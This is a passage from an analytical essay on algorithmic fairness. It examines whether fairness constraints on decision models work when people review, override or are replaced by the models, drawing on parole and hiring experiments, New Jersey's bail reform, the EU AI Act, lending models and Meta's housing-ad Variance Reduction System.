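| Average accuracy gap between races, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap between sexes, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap that chance alone would produce, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

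Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions significantly fairer than unaided judgement, with no loss of accuracy. A simpler reason for the difference may be that each participant made more decisions with the chart than without it. Daish and colleagues calculated a gap for each participant and ignored its direction, so that opposite biases would not cancel out. A participant working alone judged four black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake created a gap of 25 points. With the chart, a participant judged 16 of each, so one extra mistake created a gap of about 6 points.

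The chance row in the table assumes an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time for everyone. The reported gaps are no larger than the gaps in that row. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this comparison suggests that they did. The gap between the sexes also fell about as much as the gap between races, although the chart covered only racial bias.

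The other reported benefit has a similar problem. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without advice to 63% with the chart. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if people are right 60% of the time, more than half of their pooled refusals must be correct. The 45% is probably low because some participants refused only one or two of their eight candidates and got them wrong, which pulls down the average across participants.

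The chart made the system harder to use, and participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction only 60% of the time. It is still unknown whether the chart makes anyone fairer. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would be an easy way to find out.

### A bias exercise before screening

Many employers try to change the person instead of the screen, often with training on unconscious bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a common part of such training, the implicit association test. In this timed sorting exercise, people who more readily link one race with high status respond faster when the two share a response key. A random half of the participants did the exercise before screening résumés, and the rest did it afterwards.

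The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 rounds of screening. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two were white, two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and one was plainly unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other. The four qualified résumés were about equally good, and the simulated AI advice ranged from balanced to extremely biased. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

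| Advice | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Strongly favours white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 25% |
| Strongly favours other candidates | 9% |

People followed biased advice whichever group it favoured. Even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates when the advice strongly favoured the other candidates. This is a good argument for constraining the model, since balanced advice did no harm and needed no change to the human process. But there was no disparity for balanced advice to reduce, because participants without advice already chose evenly.

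The European professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues relied on advice far less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. One possible reason is that the applicants they assessed differed visibly in income, education and interview score. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little to separate the candidates, so they could use the advice as a tie-breaker.

Doing the exercise beforehand raised the preference for black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, it mainly made participants less likely to favour them for low-status jobs. The overall change in how job status affected preferences was statistically clear, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13% is a rough estimate.

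The exercise's effect is also small compared with that of the advice, which moved choices by about 40 points at its most biased. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the exercise makes people more resilient to biased AI, but they report no significant change in how closely people followed the advice. The exercise seems to have shifted choices in general. Participants' scores on it didn't predict their decisions, so it may have worked by reminding them of racial stereotypes. The effect of a reminder given minutes before the task could wear off long before an employer's next round of hiring.

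### New Jersey's bail reform

The Tavistock researchers had in mind much more than a short exercise. New Jersey came much closer to their idea in January 2017, when it changed the law, the deadlines and the risk tool together. The state almost stopped using money bail and allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants after a hearing. Courts had to decide on release within 48 hours, and prosecutors faced time limits for indictment and trial. Judges received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Wisconsin trial, and a new service supervised the people they released. By contrast, Kentucky's 2011 reform had mainly added a recommendation to an existing telephone call.

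According to the New Jersey courts' report for 2018 on the reform, the number of people jailed before trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, though some of that fall came before the law took effect. Black people made up about 54% of everyone in jail in both 2012 and 2018, in a state where roughly one resident in seven is black.

Whether this is a failure depends on the measure. Suppose a state jails 500 of every 100,000 black residents and 100 of every 100,000 white residents. If both numbers fall by 44%, they become 280 and 56. The difference shrinks from 400 to 224, but black residents are still five times as likely to be in jail. New Jersey's jails held thousands fewer black people, which matters more to those people than the relative disparity does. But the reform did not make jailing more equal in relative terms.

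This case challenges the idea that joint redesign also produces fairness. New Jersey redesigned both sides and greatly improved the outcome it was targeting. The law's stated aims were to rely mainly on release without money bail while ensuring that defendants came to court, protecting the public and preventing obstruction of justice. They did not include racial equality. In the earlier notation, the designers were maximising an F that did not include the racial gap, and the best design for one outcome can leave another unchanged.

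A defender of joint optimisation can fairly reply that New Jersey's experience does not refute the conditional reading, because the state never tried to equalise anything. A jail's composition also depends on whom the police arrest and what prosecutors charge them with, so it could stay the same even if judges became more even-handed. The tool's effect cannot be separated in these totals from that of the deadlines or the new detention rules, because the state changed so much at once.

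### Article 14 and the abilities it assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and justice. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, such as understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

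None of these rules applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed the duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures that support such understanding. More helpfully, the limited permission to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias now also covers organisations that use AI. The preamble states that a system's users, as well as its makers, can cause bias. A bank needs data on ethnicity to measure its final-decision gap by ethnicity, so this permission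 may matter more than the duty to oversee.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies assume abilities people lack. People scrutinise a decision less when a machine has already offered an answer. Their skills decline as software takes over parts of the task, and they feel less responsible for the result. In Green's view, giving them real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they often use it in harmful ways. An oversight rule can then make a faulty algorithm look safe and leave the overseer to take the blame. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

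The European experiment supports Green's doubts about warnings. Professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one despite a warning, which suggests that being aware of a bias is not enough to correct it.

AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes another obstacle. Participants studied two real systems, in health and welfare, and noticed that developers had built them on the biased intuitions of the people meant to check them. An overseer who shares a model's bias will not recognise it in the output.

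Green's claim is too sweeping, though. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, a tenth of the judges in one city beat the algorithm, and the Danish recruiters studied by Kaya and Bogers chose more equally than their software. How well people oversee an algorithm seems to depend partly on working conditions that an employer can change, such as the Allegheny screeners' access to the original records.

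An overseer also needs to know which kind of fairness to protect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether the overseer would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. Suppose a provider has equalised approval rates, as with the bank's lower cutoff for group b, but the loan officer believes in equal opportunity instead. The officer, whom Article 14 would count as a safeguard, could refuse some of the extra applicants in the name of fairness and reopen the gap in approval rates that the provider had closed.

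### Adding a person or redesigning the job

A bank could respond to an oversight rule by having a second officer sign off every decision. If that officer sees the same screen, has the same habit of refusing anyone below 620 and gets the same blame for defaults, the bank will still refuse the 15 extra applicants from group b, because the conditions that produced the gap haven't changed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding should also not harm their careers, as it will if managers judge staff by how many cases they process. These principles are sensible, but they address whether people can override the system, and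 people who are free to override it can also do so selectively.

Someone who reviews one file at a time cannot see a gap between groups, because each refusal in group b may look reasonable by itself. In its example of software that evaluates job interviews, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore separates checking an individual applicant's result from checking how the system works for whole groups, such as people whose first language is not English. The group check needs a lot of data. With 100 applicants in each group and equal treatment, chance will commonly produce a gap of up to 14 points in either direction, so a bank could barely distinguish the 15-point gap from chance in its first 200 decisions.

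Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of the professionals in their study and held workshops where experts discussed what to change. The professionals wanted to know when they should override the algorithm and whether their past decisions had turned out well. The researchers suggest reviewing overrides for bias, encouraging people to override only on matters a person can judge better than the algorithm, and monitoring final outcomes. They did not test any of these ideas.

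Managers could also limit the number of overrides. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, show mathematically why this may not be enough. They distinguish the person who chooses an algorithm to serve some social goal from the person who makes the individual decisions. Even if the person making the decisions can change only a small share of the algorithm's recommendations, the person choosing the algorithm may pick the wrong one by ignoring what those changes will be.

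A limit on overrides can still allow a large gap in approval rates between groups. If the bank's officers may override 5% of 200 recommendations, they can refuse ten applicants recommended for approval. Suppose both groups have the same rate of recommended approvals. With 100 applicants in each group, refusing ten people in group b opens a gap of 10 points. If group b has only 20 of the 200 applicants, ten of them recommended for approval, officers can refuse all ten, and the gap is 50 points. The largest possible gap is the limit divided by the smaller group's share of applicants, until that group has no approvals left, so a limit protects small minorities least. Virginia's guideline of 15% for pretrial officers would allow a gap of 30 points between groups of equal size, even if nobody evaded it.

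Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend explaining the goals to decision-makers and clearly defining their role. They also suggest choosing an algorithm on the assumption that people will respond in the worst possible way, which is similar to designing advice around the human policy. Explanation would help an officer who misunderstands the bank's aim, but it would have little effect on one who understands but dislikes it, or who expects to be blamed for the next default.

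### Varying the model and the process together

The decisive test is the four-cell factorial experiment described earlier. Each letter in this table is the size of the final-decision gap.

| | Unconstrained model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing process | A | B |
| Redesigned process | C | D |

With random assignment, comparing A with B tests the strong reading. Comparing A with C shows whether the redesign works without a constraint, in which case a bank might not need one. If the conditional reading is correct, the reduction under the existing process (A − B) will differ from the reduction under the new one (C − D).

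Most experiments on fair advice compare A with B. The parole study kept the advice balanced and added a chart, so it changed only the human side. New Jersey replaced its process and its tool at the same time, with no fairness constraint before or after. None of the laboratory, court or agency studies described so far tests all four combinations of a fairness constraint and a change to workflow or incentives (neither, each alone, and both together).

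Wilson and colleagues come closest to testing whether the effect of fairness constraints depends on changing the human decision process, because they varied both the bias of the advice and the timing of the exercise. Their results don't clearly support such a dependence, since the exercise did not detectably alter the effect of the advice. But a five-minute exercise is a weak redesign, participants had no established workflow to change, and the study might have missed a modest interaction.

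Sample size is one obstacle to a better test. Suppose a bank approves about half of applicants, the two groups are equal in size, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction, the size of the one in the earlier example of hidden scores. It would need about 1,400 applications in each cell, or 5,600 in total. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 50,000 in total.

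Even these figures are too low for a real workplace. A bank would have to assign each officer to a single process, because training affects all of an officer's later decisions. Decisions by the same officer resemble one another, so each adds less information than a decision by a different officer. LinkedIn, which tested its ranking on hundreds of thousands of users, could run such a trial by varying what recruiters see as well as the order of the candidates, but a county with a dozen judges could not.

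## Fully automated systems

If a bank lets its model approve and refuse loans directly, the model's output is the decision. No officer can turn down the 15 extra applicants from group b for scoring below 620, so a constraint that equalises the outputs also equalises the decisions. Selective compliance, visible scores and the fear of blame no longer matter at the point of decision. The constraint must still hold for current applicants, and Amsterdam's pilot showed that good results on old records do not guarantee this.

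Loan applicants care whether any lender will accept them and whether the loan leaves them better off. A fairness constraint that equalises one model's decisions may not equalise either of these outcomes.

### When a score counts as a decision

It is not always obvious which systems are fully automated, because a bank can employ someone to sign whatever the model recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide where the line falls in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies lenders with credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice.

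The court disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. A low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal, according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The agency as well as the lender must therefore comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court sent the case back to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption applied.

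This test is based on how lenders use the score, and it fits the earlier formula for partial compliance. If officers follow fair advice 98% of the time, equally for both groups, an old gap of 20 points shrinks to 0.4, so a fairness constraint would work almost as well as it would without the officers.

But the passage about refusals concerns only low scores. A lender can refuse nearly everyone with a low score and also some people with a high one. The officer who kept to the old cutoff of 620 did this, following every "decline" output and overriding some "approve" outputs. The law could therefore treat a score as a decision even though staff can still reopen a gap among people with high scores.

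### Fair parts, unfair whole

Most people deal with more than one automated system. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies what happens when several models, each fair in isolation, act on the same people.

In one of their examples, everyone in group b has a 75% chance of getting a loan approved by a given lender. In group a, half the people have a 50% chance and the other half are certain of approval. Both groups average 75%, so the lender satisfies demographic parity. A second lender has the same approval rates and decides independently.

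| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| One lender approves | 75% | 75% |
| At least one of two approves | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Both of two approve | 62.5% | 56.25% |

In group b, the chance of two refusals is 25% × 25%, or 6.25%. In group a, half the people never face a refusal and the other half have a 25% chance of two, so the average is 12.5%. People in group a are twice as likely to end up without a loan, although both lenders are fair. The last row applies when someone needs two approvals, such as a college place and the financial aid to take it up, and here people in group a are more likely to get both.

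Dwork and Ilvento do not think this example is much of an injustice. Having a second lender brings individuals' chances closer together, and the lenders would have to ignore real differences between people in group a to restore parity. The result depends on the lenders deciding independently. If both bought the same model and it always gave the same applicant the same answer, parity would still hold, but the second lender would refuse everyone the first had refused.

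Competition between advertisers produces a more troubling failure. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advertisement to 60% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. A grocery delivery company bids for the same space on the screen and always offers more, but it bids for 50% of the women and only 20% of the men. If p is the chance that the grocery company bids for someone and p′ is the chance that the employer does, that person sees the job ad with probability:

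(1 − p) × p′

This gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% for women and 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% for men. The employer treated the sexes identically, and the grocery company may have had an ordinary commercial reason to prefer women. Dwork and Ilvento cite Lambrecht and Tucker, who observed the same pattern in real advertising. An ad intended to be gender-neutral reached fewer women because reaching them cost more.

If the employer notices that it is reaching too few women and bids for more of them, it can equalise the overall rates for men and women and still miss a whole group of women. Suppose the only women the grocery company wants are new mothers, who make up half of the women, and the employer still cannot outbid it for them. To raise women's overall rate to 48%, the employer has to reach 96% of the other women. An audit by sex would then show parity, even though no new mother would see the job ad. The employer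 may be unable to check for this, because collecting data on who has children may be illegal.

Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy that works. The platform chooses one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and then runs that advertiser's fair bidding rule. If each advertiser gets half the slots, the job ad reaches 30% of women and 30% of men, which is the same as before for women and lower for men. If the employer gets 80% of the slots, the ad reaches 48% of both, but the grocery company loses most of its audience. The method guarantees equal reach for women and men at either setting, but someone has to choose how many people see the job ad.

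Two programs bidding against each other would produce the same gap, so it doesn't require an officer, let alone a biased one. Composition therefore supports the broad idea behind joint optimisation, that parts designed separately can work badly together. But both parts here are technical, so the failure cannot be evidence that designers neglected the people.

### What a loan does to the borrower

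A fair decision can also have bad consequences later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. Let ρ(x) be the chance that someone with score x repays, c₊ the change in score after repayment and c₋ the change after a default, which is negative. The expected change from a loan is:

Δ(x) = ρ(x) × c₊ + (1 − ρ(x)) × c₋

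Adding this up for everyone who gets a loan and dividing by the size of the group gives the change in the group's average score. People who are refused keep their score.

The first bank in these examples lent to 35 of the 100 applicants in group b when it used a single cutoff. Demographic parity required 15 more loans, of which six would be repaid and nine would not. The table assumes that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score.

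| Group b | Single cutoff | Lower cutoff (parity) |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 30 | 36 |
| Defaults | 5 | 14 |
| Change in average score if a default costs 20 points | +14.0 | +15.2 |
| If a default costs 100 points | +10.0 | +4.0 |
| If a default costs 150 points | +7.5 | −3.0 |

Parity helps the group if a default lowers a borrower's score only slightly. If a default lowers it by 100 points, the group still gains, but less than it would have without the constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 150 points, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm. Both harms occur even though approval rates are equal and no human overrides the system's decisions.

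Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm. Defaults hurt the bank too, so it stops lending before the average borrower begins to lose. They also find settings in which parity lowers a group's average score and equal opportunity does not. The example is one such setting, because the single cutoff already satisfied equal opportunity.

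An officer who refused all 15 extra applicants made the constraint ineffective, but if a default lowers a score by 150 points, the refusals also kept the group's average score from falling. In that case, removing the officer would make the constraint work but lower the average. It would also give loans to six people who would repay them, so the average is not enough to decide which result is fairer.

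The model covers one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless. Its results also depend on the bank's estimates of repayment. If the bank has underestimated group b and 12 of the 15 would repay, the extra loans raise the group's average by 1.5 points, even when a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that underestimating a group narrows the range of cases in which fairness criteria cause decline. Their experiments with American credit scores from 2003 matched the theory, but they had to assume how loans would change the scores.

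A bank could constrain the later outcome directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method that uses data the bank collects on what happened to earlier applicants, such as their savings, to limit the risk that a new model will harm a group. The method does not need a formula for how loans affect people, but the bank has to follow applicants for long enough to observe these outcomes.

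In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine when a fairer lending policy also benefits the bank. At the bank's break-even point, one more loan costs it nothing on average today. If that loan leaves the borrower less costly for the bank to deal with than refusal would, lending a little more to the disadvantaged group pays off later. This holds for a policy that never lowers any group's approval rate. If the policy also approves fewer people in the advantaged group, it pays off only if the bank gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged one.

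They also found that a bank that measures success by accuracy can improve its figures because its customers are worse off. Refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error, but a borrower whose finances have collapsed is easy to refuse correctly.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has applied a fairness constraint to a live system in which no employee decides individual cases. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to determine which Facebook users saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, the settlement required Meta to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to introduce a new Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads.

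Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bids. Once a housing ad is running, the VRS compares each group's share of all ad showings to the eligible audience over the past 30 days with its share of this ad's showings so far. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men received 50% of all ad showings but 40% of the housing ad's, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%, meaning that a tenth of the housing ad's showings would have to move from women to men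 for the shares to match.

The VRS reduces the variance by changing the bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.02, for a total value of 0.12. It loses to a rival ad worth 0.13. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total value rises to 0.15 and the housing ad wins. The part of the system that chooses the change uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but does not receive the user's sex or race. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes to measure the variance.

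Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results, most recently in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report listed on the case page. The table compares that report with Guidehouse's first, from June 2023, for ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

| Share of housing ads within the limit | First report: required | Achieved | Fifth report: required | Achieved |
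|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including the stricter later ones. But Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied, and it received no information about costs.

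Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying pairs of identical ads and labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS. The ads were actually for products such as golf, hair care and university courses, because Meta may reject housing ads without the label. The researchers spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. For sex, it was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs. The researchers did not know Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. Delivery still clearly shifted, with black users receiving 60–65% of the hair product ad's showings without the VRS and 43–44% with it.

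For the same $20, the VRS reduced the number of people who saw the ad by an average of 9.8% across all 36 pairs and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down" because it narrows a gap without helping anyone. These results depend on the housing label changing nothing except the VRS. Each ad was also small, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large landlord's campaign.

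The settlement allowed this result because it set no minimum for how many people an ad should reach and counted showings instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance would be zero. The advocacy group Upturn (2025) also uses this example against the system. The targets also gave every ad equal weight, regardless of its size. Using 2024 data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of ads, which accounted for 79% of all showings. They do not claim that Meta did this.

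Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the VRS met its first targets. Meta later extended it voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it had no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of showings went to black users, much closer to the result without the VRS.

They also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for black men, black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money, so the loss of reach came from Meta's design and fairness did not require it. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting by race or sex, so they could not easily use this method themselves, and Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

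It is unclear whether the VRS still runs. According to a Justice Department announcement from January 2023, the system was to be under court oversight until 27 June 2026, and there appears to be no public statement about what happened afterwards. Meta's help page still treated housing, employment and financial ads as a special category in a copy that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in September. This suggests that Meta has kept the category, but it is weak evidence about whether the VRS still runs.

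### Has the social side only moved?

A defender of joint optimisation can argue that full automation only relocates the social subsystem. At Meta, lawyers and officials chose to count showings and to let advertisers bear the cost. Advertisers set budgets and label their own ads. Users' past clicks shape the estimates that determine who wins each auction. ProPublica quotes Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had sued the company, as saying that eliminating algorithmic bias was never a question of feasibility but "a question of will". American regulators similarly warn in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that developers may rely on flawed assumptions about users or about the practices their system replaces.

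Appeals can create a gap between groups even when a fully automated model approves both at the same rate. Suppose a bank's model approves 50 of 100 applicants in each group. Of those refused, 20 people in group a appeal but only 4 in group b, perhaps because those in group b expect to lose. Staff treat every appeal alike and grant half of them, so the final totals are 60 approvals in group a and 52 in group b, a gap of 8 percentage points. The bank could close the gap by reviewing every refusal or by helping people to appeal, and either would change the human process.

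The opposing view is that a principle broad enough to cover these systems no longer predicts anything, because people choose the purpose, data and budget of every automated system. The competing ads support this objection. People's shopping habits made women's attention expensive, but the gap follows from the bidding formula, and the platform can remove it by changing the order of two steps in its software, without changing anyone's habits, job or pay. Splitting the budget among four campaigns was also a technical fix, and it reached more people with the same users and the same $20.

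The lending model is harder to classify. Whether parity harms group b depends on how many borrowers repay and how much a default hurts them, which are facts about people and institutions. But borrowers do not work for the bank, and counting them as part of the social subsystem would broaden that term about as much as Xu and Gao's framework does.

The objection is right about the broadest version of the principle, but it does not refute the appeals example. In that example, a defender of the principle can identify the people involved and predict how they will affect the gap. If the same share of each group appeals and staff still treat every appeal alike, the gap should not open. If it does, the explanation was wrong.

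Meta's system would allow a similar test. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost of compliance with its advertisers, and they cite simulations by Baumann and colleagues in which levelling down was a risk unless the platform did so. Meta could change this business arrangement without changing how the VRS adjusts delivery. It could run ads with and without the VRS, charging the extra cost to the advertiser in half the cases and absorbing it in the other half. If the loss of reach disappears when Meta pays, the effect of the constraint depends on a human arrangement, even though no person decides who sees the ad. If reach falls by a tenth whoever pays, the software is causing the loss.
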